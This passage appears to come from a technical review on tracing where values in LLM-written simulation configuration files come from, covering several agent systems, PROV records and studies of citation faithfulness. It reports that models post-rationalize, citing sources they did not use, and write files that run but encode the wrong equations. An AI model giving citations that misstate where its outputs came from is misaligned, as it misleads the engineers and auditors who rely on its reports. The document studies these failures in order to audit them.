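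A file was valid if it had the structure that GEOS requires. To be accepted, a simulation also had to finish, pass physics checks, and have inputs and outputs that matched the request. The agent was not allowed to repair a failed attempt.

| Configuration | Valid files | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
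| With structural corrections as well | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With values calculated by rule as well | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation and examples, the model could write a GEOS file, even though the format has about 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes, but it still got the numbers wrong. In the third configuration, all 10 plume attempts had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. In 9 of the 10 two-well attempts, the well pressures did not have the requested relation to the pressure in the rock, and the other failed a pressure limit before it could run.

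These values are hard to copy from an example because they depend on other choices in the file. The pressure in the rock at depth h is

p = p₀ + ρ g h

where p₀ is the pressure at the top, ρ the density of the salt water and g the acceleration of gravity. (The real calculation lets the density vary with depth.) The request fixed p₀ at 101,325 Pa, but ρ comes from the fluid model. At a depth of 2,500 m, a density of 1,000 kg/m³ gives 24.6 MPa and 1,050 kg/m³ gives 25.9 MPa. The request also required the injection well to stay below 1.2 times the initial pressure in the rock, so an error in the rock pressure carries over to the well. A model that takes a plausible pressure from an example file will usually get a number that belongs to some other density or depth.

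The values calculated by rule were the correct ones and the easiest to trace, since anyone can open the script and repeat the calculation. However, the team developed the rules while working on these same two problems, so the result of 20 out of 20 does not show how well they would work on a new problem. The rules also depended on the structural corrections. When the team reran 20 saved files with the calculated values but without the corrections, only 9 passed.

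### Wrong inputs that pass the checks

In two other cases from the same work, wrong values caused no visible problem. During development, Taverniers and colleagues requested an injection of 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The model wrote files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kg/s and did not stop the injection on time. The simulations still passed a physics check that compared the carbon dioxide stored in the rock with the amount injected.

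The check passed because both sides of the comparison came from the same wrong number. The requested injection was 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, or about 252 million kg. Injecting 10 kg/s for the full 3,650 days would total about 3.2 billion kg, more than twelve times as much, and the simulated rock would correctly contain all of it. Only a comparison with the request reveals the mistake. The team then added rules that build the injection schedule and checks that compare it with the request, and five further runs passed.

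In the other case, the team deliberately planted seven errors, one at a time, in a working file and switched off the input checks to see what the simulator and the physics checks would catch by themselves. They caught five. One of the two they missed gave the caprock, the tight layer that keeps the gas underground, the same permeability as the storage rock below it. The caprock no longer worked as a seal, but the checked results barely changed over the simulated period.

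This error is awkward for traceability because the permeability was a sensible value for the storage layer, and a label tracing it to the description of that layer would have been true, even though the value ended up in the wrong place. One of the system's input checks would also miss the error, since it only tests whether at least one permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. For a request of 100 millidarcies (the usual unit), a value from about 8 to 1,200 in any layer would pass. A useful link therefore has to record which layer the source was describing.

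Changes to numerical settings can go undetected in the same way. In a further test, the team raised the initial time step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and turned off a safeguard in the solver. The simulation finished and passed its physics checks, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.57%, well above the team's 1% limit.

### Simulations that solve the wrong equations

Song and colleagues measured how often a simulation runs but does not represent what the user described. They wrote 220 requests for MOOSE, an open-source program for problems that combine several kinds of physics, such as heat and deformation. An expert wrote a correct input file for each request. MOOSE suits this kind of study because its input files list each term of the equations separately, so a program can work out which equations a file encodes.

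The researchers compared those equations with the expert's and gave each file an Intent Fidelity Score:

score = 1 − (weight of the failed checks) / (weight of all checks)

The checks cover the terms of the equations, the boundary and initial conditions, some coefficients, and whether the problem changes over time. Mistakes in the structure of the equations weigh more than mistakes in a parameter. For example, if all the checks together weigh 10 and a missing heat source weighs 3, the file scores 0.7. In the study, a file counts as faithful if it scores at least 0.85.

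The agents first repaired their files using only MOOSE's error messages, as most agents do. The researchers then replaced these with a list of mismatches between each file's equations and the intended ones. The percentages are shares of all 220 requests.

| Model | Feedback during repair | Runs and is faithful | Runs but is not faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 43.2% | 40.0% |
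| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation mismatches | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equation mismatches | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation mismatches | 60.0% | 27.7% |

When the models received only error messages as feedback, nearly half of the files that ran did not encode the intended physics (88 of 183 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). Feedback about the equations helped all three models, but more than a quarter of the requests still ended with a file that ran and was wrong. One reason is that the agent did not have the expert's equations during the repair. It compared its file with its own reading of the request, so a misreading could go undetected.

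A file counted as running if MOOSE started solving before the first error, or if no error appeared within two seconds, so some of these simulations might have failed later. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a correct value with no recorded origin is still as hard to trace as a wrong one.

For individual parameters, the 40% figure is probably too low, because the score is not very sensitive to wrong numbers. Among 766 imperfect files that the models wrote without any feedback, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties. These files had an average score of 0.94, so most would have counted as faithful. The researchers also introduced errors into working files and ran 30 pairs of simulations comparing the correct and altered versions. All the simulations converged, and some files with a wrong coefficient scored close to 1 even though their results were clearly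 wrong.

Song and colleagues therefore added a separate score for material values. They could apply it to 176 files from one set of outputs, and 32 of those files had the right equations but poorly matching material values. A program can detect a missing term by reading the file alone, but it needs the request or a reference that gives the value to detect that a thermal conductivity should be 15 instead of 10.

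## Ways to keep each value linked to its source

Published systems try to keep each value linked to its source in four ways. They choose the model's examples by fixed rules, extract values into a record that a person can inspect, have ordinary code supply the numbers, or keep the whole reviewed case together. None of these systems gives every value in a configuration file a link that remains after a repair. But they lose different information, so an agent could combine their methods.

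### Choosing the examples by rule

PhyNiKCE, the OpenFOAM agent of Fan and colleagues, uses fixed rules to decide which examples the model sees. Before anyone makes a request, a program converts each tutorial into a JSON record containing its configuration files and the three labels the agent searches by: solver, turbulence model and compressibility.

The record also contains the tutorial's path, which an auditor needs most. One record in the paper has a path that includes "pimpleFoam" and "LES" (a way of simulating large eddies directly), but its labels are simpleFoam and a Spalart-Allmaras turbulence model, probably because the files belong to the steady first stage of a larger example. Someone with only the labels would look for the tutorial in the wrong folder.

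The conversion removes decorative headers and "other non-functional content", which may include comments explaining a tutorial's settings, so some justifications could be lost before the agent starts. The program also adds information the tutorials lack by reading the header files of OpenFOAM's source code to find which entries each boundary condition requires, such as the heat-capacity ratio in a compressible total-pressure condition.

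When the agent needs a file, it calls one of five search routines, or retrievers, depending on what it is writing.

| What the agent is writing | Retriever | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties, and boundary conditions it has to infer | Cascading Fallback | A few examples from the closest tutorials |
| Numerical schemes in system/fvSchemes | All-Model | Examples that suit the solver and the turbulence model |
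| Solver controls in system/fvSolution | Data-Driven Template | One template built from many tutorials |
| Boundary conditions of a known type | Multi-Source | Examples, plus the rule from the source code |
| A correction after a failed run | Heuristic Keyword | The smallest blocks that contain the faulty setting |

"A few" usually means three to five examples at most. The same query should return the same examples each time, as long as the step that shortens a long list of matches is also deterministic. An auditor can therefore repeat the search and see which examples the agent gave the model. This is harder when an agent picks examples by similarity of wording.

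But the model still writes the final file. Its prompt contains the retrieved examples, the conditions from the request, and instructions to look for common patterns, choose the most suitable settings and give no explanations. In one example from the paper, the agent looks up the scheme for epsilon and finds five candidates. Three are "Gauss upwind", one is "bounded Gauss upwind" and one is "bounded Gauss linearUpwind limited". If the finished file contains "Gauss upwind", three candidates match it, and the model may not have copied any of them.

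The candidates in that example also have no paths, only labels from sample_setup_0 to sample_setup_4. The knowledge base has the paths, so the agent could save a short list connecting each label to its tutorial. This would add almost no overhead.

PhyNiKCE also logs the rule it used in a repair. Fan and colleagues give the example "Corrected div(phi,U) using bounded Gauss upwind from Incompressible Flow Template". This entry records the setting, its new value and the kind of template, but not the old value, the tutorial file or the OpenFOAM release. Two model calls come between the retrieved block and the repaired file. In the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed the error and wrote advice, which the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash then applied. The log could therefore correctly record what the agent retrieved even if the repaired file contains something else.

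The paper's claim that the system traces every parameter to a rule in the knowledge base seems too strong. The experiments measured whether simulations ran and gave correct results, not whether the links were correct. The rules also can't cover values that come from the user's request, such as the angle of a wing, which the agent set to 0° in some runs when the user had asked for 10°.

### Extracting values before writing the file

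Values specific to one reactor, such as its power or the length of a pipe, are usually spread across reports, drawings and spreadsheets, and tutorials don't contain them. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that collects these values for the System Analysis Module (SAM), an Argonne National Laboratory program that calculates flow and heat in advanced nuclear reactors. SAM treats a reactor as a network of one-dimensional parts such as pipes, pumps and heat exchangers.

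A vision model converts each page of a PDF into text, including tables and equations, and the system stores every passage with its file name and page number. Another model describes the figures. When the agent looks for a value, the system finds the passages closest in meaning to its question and returns an answer that cites the pages. The agent then writes the extracted parameters, with references to their sources, into a YAML file (another structured text format, designed to be easy to read). An engineer can correct and approve this file before the agent writes the input for SAM.

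This is a good time for an engineer to review the values, because they can compare each one with its source page without reading SAM's input format. In the nozzle case, the record might contain the pressure ratio of 2.3 and the page of the test report it came from. If the agent had taken the ratio from the wrong test, the engineer could notice before anyone ran a simulation.

Abulawi and colleagues tested the agent on four cases. Two used only spreadsheets: a one-meter vertical pipe of liquid sodium, and a fuel channel in which rising temperature reduces the nuclear reaction. The agent used all 30 values supplied for the pipe and all 49 for the channel. The other two cases were the core of the Advanced Burner Test Reactor, a conceptual sodium-cooled design, and the primary loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment. For these, the agent had to combine PDFs with images. It found 45 of the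 51 items it needed from the PDFs and all 37 from the images.

All four models ran and behaved as expected. For example, the unheated pipe had the same temperature at both ends, as it should. The simulations ran despite the six missing PDF items, so a successful run would not have revealed the gaps. The counts describe how much information reached the model. They don't measure how many page references were correct, and Abulawi and colleagues don't present them as a formal test of quality.

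Some of the 37 image items were not written in the images. For the molten salt loop, the agent read coordinates at the corners of a schematic and used them to calculate the length of each part. In an invented example, a pipe from a height of 0.5 m to 2.1 m is 1.6 m long. If the agent misread 2.1 as 2.7, it would get 2.2 m, which looks just as plausible. The record should therefore contain the two coordinates as well as a reference to the drawing, so that an auditor can check the length quickly.

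The main weakness is that the model can add values after the engineer has approved the record. The prompt for writing the SAM file instructs the model to infer all missing blocks, functions, boundary conditions and solver parameters using good engineering practice, so the final file can contain values the engineer has never seen. AutoSAM flags assumptions when it detects a gap, as it did for the test reactor's core, but it may not detect every gap. Spreadsheet values also enter the file at this stage. Their source is obvious, but they bypass the YAML record.

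In the nozzle case, the turbulence intensity and the solver tolerance would probably enter this way. A simple program could compare the final file with the approved record and list every value that appears only in the file. The engineer's second review would then cover only those values and be much shorter than the first.

Later corrections cause a similar problem. In the test reactor case, a user noticed that the pressure was too high. The agent traced this to an incorrect form loss (a coefficient for the pressure lost at bends and junctions) and updated the input. If an agent corrects only the input file, the approved record will be out of date.

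Taverniers and colleagues propose a design that would address this, but they have not built it. It combines a typed intermediate representation with a change record. In a typed representation, each field accepts only one kind of content, so code can reject a pressure without a unit or a temperature in a pressure field. The change record would preserve each value's link to its source through generation, correction, repair and checking. AutoSAM, by contrast, attaches its references to a file that the agent writes before the simulation input exists.

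Their GEOS system already includes one part of the proposal. When the model repairs a user-supplied file, it must specify the exact attribute or element to change, and code rejects ambiguous edits. A change record could take the old value, new value and location directly from such an edit. When the model repairs a file it generated itself, it may return a complete new version, and code would have to compare the two versions to find what changed.

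The origin in a typed record still has to be filled in. If the model supplies the origin, it could invent a source such as "handbook, page 12", just as it could invent the value.

### Letting code supply the numbers

An agent can avoid this problem for some values by having ordinary code supply them and log how it got them. Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues (2026), in *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain*, built an assistant that does this for a chip laboratory in Italy. A phototransistor detects light and amplifies the resulting current by a factor called its gain. Engineers adjust the gain through the manufacturing recipe, but a production run takes months, so they want to predict the gain first.

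The assistant runs Llama 3.1 on a local machine and gives it two tools. One takes a recipe and returns a predicted gain, a standard error and a rating of how far to trust the prediction. The other takes a target gain and returns recipes that should reach it. The language model selects a tool and its arguments, ordinary code runs the statistical model, and the language model puts the result into a sentence. A panel beside the answer shows the tool, its arguments and the values it returned. If no tool fits a question, the language model is supposed to request the missing inputs.

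The same method would help with the inlet turbulence energy of the nozzle. A log entry such as "inlet_k(U = 100, I = 0.05) = 37.5" identifies which of the possible combinations of speed and intensity produced the result. But if the language model picked the 0.05 itself, the intensity is logged but still has no source. A stricter tool could refuse plain numbers and accept only references to values that already have a recorded origin. Then a user would have to supply the intensity, or the code would have to use a default and label it as one.

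The assistant described by Amirabgir and colleagues takes every number from a tool, but the language model still writes the sentence that the engineer reads and could copy a number wrongly. Their claim that the assistant cannot fabricate a numerical result is therefore nearly right. The panel makes a copying mistake easy to spot, but Amirabgir and colleagues have not tested the assistant's conversations in a controlled study. The risk is easier to remove for a configuration file, since code can write the returned value straight into the file.

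A fully traced number can also be inaccurate. The statistical models were trained on only 13 or 14 production runs. For runs left out of training, the simple model used as a cross-check explained only about 11 to 16% of the variation in gain, with a typical error of more than 110 for a device whose gain might be 1,000. The paper acknowledges this and recommends the predictions only for screening.

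A log should include a tool's own defaults. For example, the tool that suggests recipes searches 3,750 combinations of three settings but keeps the oxide thickness and the resistivity spread at their central values. Each suggested recipe therefore depends on two values that neither the engineer nor the language model chose.

#### Material databases

Constants mostly need to be looked up rather than calculated. *From Code to Figure* (Uehlein, Held and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulates solids after a very short laser pulse. The team keeps the program's material data in a separate version-controlled database, which saves every revision with its author and date. The input file for each run refers to the database, and users can override individual values for that run.

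This workflow doesn't use a language model, but it would suit an agent well. The agent would write "air", and the code would look up the heat-capacity ratio of 1.4. An engineer would need to check the entry for air only once, however many simulations used it.

Each output file also stores the program's revision, any uncommitted source code changes, the input file and the run's log. An auditor can check the input file to see whether a user overrode a value. The database's revision is not listed. If somebody later corrects a misprinted ratio of 1.04 to 1.4, the word "air" in an old input file will not show which ratio the run used, unless the program's revision also identifies the database's revision.

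If a simulation uses 1.4 for the heat capacity ratio of air, version control shows who entered the value and when, but the source handbook needs its own field. Looking up a value in a database also doesn't ensure that it suits the simulation. The agent could retrieve the value for dry air when the test conditions are humid, and the link to the source would still be accurate.

### Keeping the reviewed case together

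Xiao and colleagues keep a reviewed simulation in a folder they call a case bundle. It contains the configuration files, scripts, review notes, geometry, the code that processes the results and a list of important files. The team manages the configuration files, scripts and notes with Git, a version-control program.

In Build mode, the agent develops a bundle's case while an engineer checks it closely. In Replay mode, it applies the approved procedure to new variants. For the fuel injectors, the engineer reviewed the first three geometries, including the mesh, the names of the inlets and walls, the starting distribution of liquid, and the results. The agent then turned the repeated steps into scripts for the remaining geometries.

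An auditor can review one set of decisions for 140 simulations. If an agent had written each case from scratch, there could have been 140 different solver tolerances to explain. Four other language models later replayed the bundle on one geometry each, and all four succeeded. They worked very differently, making between 56 and 145 tool calls, but this matters less when the physical and numerical settings come from the bundle rather than the model.

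The bundle changed during the batch. For example, dropped connections interrupted mesh preparation for some variants, so the agent moved this step to scheduled jobs on the cluster. The team kept each correction in the bundle and applied it to later variants. The reported corrections affected how the jobs ran and how the scripts processed the results, but a change to a physical setting would also reach only the later variants. An auditor therefore needs to know which revision of the bundle produced each of the 140 results.

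A bundle traces decisions and files better than it traces values. For any line in a configuration file, Git can show which revision last changed it, who saved that revision, and with what message. If the agent wrote all of fvSolution at once, every line leads to the same revision and perhaps a message like "add solver settings". In that history, a tolerance copied from a tutorial looks the same as one the model made up. The review notes may contain better reasons, but only for the choices the engineer noticed.

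The bundle also leaves out routine logs unless someone needs them as evidence, and its listed contents don't include the model's prompts and replies. Unless the team saves the prompts and replies elsewhere, nobody can search them later for the origin of a value. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes a record for software development that would preserve some of this information. For each run of a language model, it contains the approved starting state, the path the run took, the final check's decision and the approved result. The team also records the prompt, model version and settings beforehand. In a simulation project, these records would identify the run that introduced a value, but not the value's source.

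### One nozzle value as a record

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published PROV, a general model for provenance records. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file or a value. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be an engineer, an organization or a program.

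Suppose the nozzle's scheme for epsilon was originally "Gauss limitedLinear 1", a method that smears sharp changes less than "Gauss upwind" but is also less robust. The agent copied it from a tutorial. In PROV's own notation, which software can read, the record could look like this:

```
document
  prefix nz <urn:example:nozzle:>

  entity(nz:tutorialA, [nz:release="OpenFOAM v2312",
         prov:location="tutorials/caseA/system/fvSchemes"])
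  entity(nz:epsilon1, [prov:value="Gauss limitedLinear 1",
         prov:location="system/fvSchemes, div(phi,epsilon)",
         nz:status="assumption"])
  activity(nz:write1)
  agent(nz:model, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

  used(nz:write1, nz:tutorialA, -)
  wasGeneratedBy(nz:epsilon1, nz:write1, -)
  wasDerivedFrom(nz:epsilon1, nz:tutorialA)
  wasAssociatedWith(nz:write1, nz:model, -)
endDocument
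```

The first half of the record describes the tutorial, the value, the act of writing the file and the language model, and the second half connects them. The prefix "prov:" marks names from the standard, and "nz:" marks names from this project. A dash marks an omitted optional detail, such as the time.

Now suppose the simulation crashes and the error log points to this setting. The agent finds five candidates in other tutorials and chooses "Gauss upwind" from one of them. It adds these lines to the record, before the last one:

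```
  entity(nz:log1, [prov:location="log.sonicFoam"])
  entity(nz:candidate1, [nz:release="OpenFOAM v2312",
         prov:location="tutorials/caseB/system/fvSchemes"])
  // candidates 2 to 5 have the same form
  entity(nz:epsilon2, [prov:value="Gauss upwind",
         prov:location="system/fvSchemes, div(phi,epsilon)",
         nz:status="assumption"])
  activity(nz:repair1)

  used(nz:repair1, nz:log1, -)
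  used(nz:repair1, nz:epsilon1, -)
  used(nz:repair1, nz:candidate1, -)
  // likewise for candidates 2 to 5
  wasGeneratedBy(nz:epsilon2, nz:repair1, -)
  wasInvalidatedBy(nz:epsilon1, nz:repair1, -)
  wasDerivedFrom(nz:epsilon2, nz:candidate1)
  alternateOf(nz:epsilon2, nz:epsilon1)
  wasAssociatedWith(nz:repair1, nz:model, -)
```

The repair creates a new entity instead of overwriting the old value, marks the old entity as no longer valid, and records that both are versions of the same setting. This keeps earlier reviews attached to the values they covered. If an engineer had approved "Gauss limitedLinear 1" after testing it on a finer mesh, the approval would belong to epsilon1, and a program could report that epsilon2 has none. If the record had only one entry per setting, the approval would appear next to a value the engineer had never seen.

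PROV also separates "used" from "wasDerivedFrom". An activity can use one entity and generate another that is not derived from it. The agent used all five candidates, but the record has a "wasDerivedFrom" line linking the new value to only one. With PhyNiKCE's method, the agent could not justify that line, because three of the candidates had the same text and the model wrote the file itself. The line would be justified if the model returned only the candidate's number and code copied the entry into the file. If the model types the text, an accurate record has five "used" lines for the candidates and no "wasDerivedFrom" line.

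The agent's code should write these lines, because the model could omit some of them. After each repair, the code also has to compare the old and new files and create a new entity for every value that changed, including any that the model changed by accident. A case with 200 values might need a thousand lines or more, which is too many to read through, but a program could display the chain for one value when an auditor selects it.

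### What exchange formats can hold

PROV has no standard attributes for a value's physical unit, its justification, or whether it is an assumption. The project in the example added its own attribute, "nz:status", which another company's software would not be able to interpret. Companies that regularly exchange simulations therefore use more specialized formats, but most of these describe things larger than a single value.

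SSP (System Structure and Parameterization) is a format for exchanging simulation models made up of connected parts. The Modelica Association's *SSP Layered Standard for Traceability (SSP-LS-Traceability) v1.0.0 released* (2025) announces an extension for sending traceability and credibility information along with the models. prostep ivip's *Fact Sheet*, written while the extension was still in development, describes two file types. One holds "traceability resources", their metadata and the links between them, and the other holds structured metadata for any kind of simulation resource.

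The links in this description connect resources, such as a model and the report that supports it. The extension also allows general keyword-value pairs, so a company could store "div(phi,epsilon)" with its value and source. But the receiving company would have to know what the keywords mean, just as with "nz:status".

ISO 10303-243, known as MoSSEC, is part of a large family of product data standards. ISO (2021) describes its subject as modeling and simulation information in collaborative systems engineering. The committee draft, whose scope Genorma reproduces, gives more detail and includes the people and organizations involved, the definitions of models and "key values", and an audit trail of planned and completed work. This scope comes closer to covering single values, but the word "key" suggests that it covers only selected ones. MoSSEC would suit the nozzle's pressure ratio, which a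 customer and a supplier might need to agree on, better than it would suit the choice of scheme for epsilon.

Another part of the same family does deal with individual parameters. Its scope covers assigning a value to a parameter, overriding that assignment, and assigning a value based on a test method (ISO, 2018). These distinctions help an auditor tell a measured value from one that somebody later replaced. However, the standard is about data on products and product categories, and few OpenFOAM users are likely to adopt it for solver settings.

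A company that already uses SSP could include the detailed PROV record as a single file in the package it sends and link it to the model and the report. The receiving engineer could then trace a value such as "Gauss upwind" to its tutorial, if the package also contains the tutorial file or identifies the exact OpenFOAM release.

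## Checking that a recorded source is the true one

A trace link can be wrong in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not contain the value, or it may contain the value although the model got it elsewhere. Suppose the record for the nozzle traces the heat-capacity ratio of 1.4 to the dry-air table in a gas-property handbook. An auditor can find the handbook and read 1.4 in the table, but the record would look the same if the language model had written 1.4 from its training and then cited a page that agrees.

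If ordinary code copied the value and logged the copy, the log shows where the value came from. Checking the source is harder when a language model wrote the value or its link to a source. Most research on this problem comes from question answering, where models attach citations to sentences.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Systems that search before they write rarely cite dead links, but the pages they cite often don't support the specific facts. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the strongest commercial models, at least 94% of the cited links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in only 39 to 77% of cases. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80%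 to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten scientific documents per question, some of them irrelevant. The organizers had marked 90% of the documents GPT-5.5 cited and 100% of those Claude cited as relevant, but the cited documents supported only 42% and 53% of the claims in the models' answers. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models wrote mostly from what they had learned in training. That is plausible, but they measured whether the cited documents supported the claims, not whether the models used the documents, and they relied on a single judge model and 47 questions.

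*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors to the step that introduced them, in three systems where several agents pass notes to each other. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the main agent, which assembles the final report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in that report. Steps that handled one document at a time had the lowest error rates. AI-Q's extracted snippets had a 3.8% error rate, compared with 62% for its summaries of all the documents from a search. A simulation agent should therefore record a link when it reads a single tutorial or page, and code should copy that link through the later steps. Links that the model reconstructs after merging five examples are likely to be less accurate.

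### Citations that the model did not use

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

Researchers tested Command R+, a model built to cite its sources. After it answered a question, they added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a document that had not supplied it, and asked the question again. When the new answer contained the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

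The 57% is the share of planted documents that were cited in the test condition where planting worked best. It shows that a few matching words can get a document cited, but it is not a rate for ordinary use. People often misread it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, reports that current systems post-rationalize up to 57% of their citations.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They added a control that Wallat and colleagues had not run, using the same documents without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the plot summary instead. Citations moved in this way in 9 to 15% of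 cases across three sets of Wikipedia questions, but in only 3% on a set of web pages.

The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of the document, the rate without the planted words was 100%, because the test had selected documents that the model cited anyway. The rate of 79 to 90% with the planted words therefore does not show that those words caused the citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained further to find correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

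A citation that moves to the altered document is still weak evidence about the first answer, which may well have come from the Ledger article. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered document does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test that is closer to simulation work because it changes values. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it was reading the passages, whereas if it repeated the original, it was answering from memory.

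Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four largest of the six models tested, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. An auditor therefore cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart by whether they carry a citation.

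These models have at most 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones that now write simulation files, and nobody has run the same test on configuration values. The rates may differ there, but the concern still applies, because a value such as 1.4 for the heat capacity ratio of air is so common in training texts that a model hardly needs the handbook to produce it.

### Matching the value and its unit

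The cheapest test asks whether the source contains the value. For a link with the fields described earlier, a program can do this in five steps:

1. Open the recorded source in the recorded version.
2. Go to the recorded location.
3. Read the value there and convert its unit to the one in the configuration file.
4. Apply the recorded transformation.
5. Compare the result with the file, allowing for rounding.

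The check on the nozzle's inlet pressure multiplies the standard's value, 101.325 kPa (101,325 Pa), by 2.3. The result is 233,047.5 Pa, which rounds to the 233,048 in the file, so the link passes.

The program has to compare whole entries. A plain text search for "1.4" also finds 1.41 and 21.4, and a search for "Gauss upwind" finds "bounded Gauss upwind", which is a different scheme. Abbas and colleagues had a small problem like this when their script matched "1982" inside "1982-83". The program should also compare the quantity's name and the conditions, since a table of gas properties lists ratios for many gases.

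Matching each value against its recorded source catches sources that don't exist or don't contain the value. It cannot catch post-rationalization, in which a model produces a value first and then looks for a page to support it, because the model will usually find one that matches.

Asking a second model whether the page supports the value has the same weakness. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, such a checker did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. It missed even visible contradictions. The researchers had replaced the original values in the passages, so none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory gave a value that appeared in the cited passage, and exact matching would have flagged all of them. In normal use, the handbook and the model's memory would both give 1.4, and neither check could show which one the model had used.

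### Removing or altering the source

To test whether the AI model used the recorded source, an auditor has to run the model again with a different input. This requires the saved prompt and the same version of the model.

In a removal test, the auditor takes the source out of the prompt and sees whether the value changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses the result as a score:

score = Pr(value | source present) − Pr(value | source removed)

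Suppose the agent writes a pressure ratio of 2.3 in 20 of 20 runs with the request sentence and in none without it. The score is 1, so the sentence supplied the value. Now suppose the agent writes a heat-capacity ratio of 1.4 in 20 of 20 runs with the handbook page and in 19 of 20 without it. The score is only 0.05, but the agent may still have taken 1.4 from the page when it was available and from memory or another document when it wasn't, so the low score doesn't prove that the agent ignored the page.

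This ambiguity limits the test in practice. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) reports on systems that answer questions from a network of linked facts. Removing the cited items often changed the answer, but the systems were still right in more than 30% of cases. Abbas and colleagues scored removal tests by how often they ranked a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages. Chance would score 0.5, and removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67. The best of the ten methods they tested compares the probability the model gives to the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, which they consider too low to act on, because the method detects what the model could have answered from memory and not what it used.

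An alteration test is more informative. For the heat-capacity ratio, it would work like this:

1. Replace 1.4 with a nearby false value, such as 1.37, everywhere in a copy of the prompt.
2. Run the model several times with its original settings.
3. If the file contains 1.37, the model took the value from the prompt. If it still contains 1.4, the value came from memory or from a copy that the auditor overlooked.

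Overlooked copies can badly distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages' text but not their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. In an OpenFOAM prompt, the ratio could appear in a tutorial's 0/p file and also be calculated from the gas properties in its constant folder.

The largest Qwen model also answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one. It did so in 8.5% of cases when the date was 2 to 5 years off and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The model often gave both dates and said the source seemed to be wrong. Such a warning would be useful in an engineering agent, but an agent that must return only the file has no place to include it.

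Either test shows how the model responds to a prompt now, which is only indirect evidence of what happened in the original run. If all ten reruns follow the altered page, it is reasonable to infer that the original run followed the original page.

### The smallest text that reproduces a value

Removal and alteration both start from a suspected source. BLIP, the system that Lin and colleagues built around their idea of verifiable provenance, finds one. It searches the input of a single model call for a small passage that is enough to produce the same answer, in two stages:

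1. BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the answer matches the original. If this takes too long, it starts from the full text and cuts it down.
2. It then deletes sentences from the remaining text, one at a time or in growing batches, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. It stops when removing any single remaining sentence would change the answer.

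The text BLIP selects always reproduces the answer, because BLIP checks this at every step. In tests on five collections of documents, the selection was about 3 to 11% of the original text, and finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the question. Lin and colleagues also tested BLIP on two sets of questions about tables, where they knew which rows held the answer. The selection always included those rows, and in 96 to 100% of cases it contained nothing else. Eight people who used the selected passages to check answers said the passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time.

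For a configuration file, the auditor could count two outputs as the same if they give the entry being traced the same value. BLIP would then have to search separately for each value. Writing a case might take 7 calls, one per file, while tracing 200 values would take about as much compute as 240 calls. That is reasonable for a safety case but wasteful for solver settings that nobody will question.

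A passage can also be sufficient to reproduce an answer without being its source. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about a paper's publication year, for which the search can return a reference-list entry that happens to contain the same year. The search also does poorly when the answer combines many items. For the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is 3, BLIP could return just the number 3. The nozzle's scheme for epsilon has this problem, because one of the five candidates may be enough to reproduce "Gauss upwind" even if the model chose it because three of them agreed.

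BLIP covers only one model call, so if one call diagnoses an error and another edits the file, the auditor has to trace the value through both.

### Values that came from training

If the model still gives 5% for the nozzle's turbulence intensity after every removal, the value almost certainly came from training, and the auditor might want to know which training texts the model learned it from.

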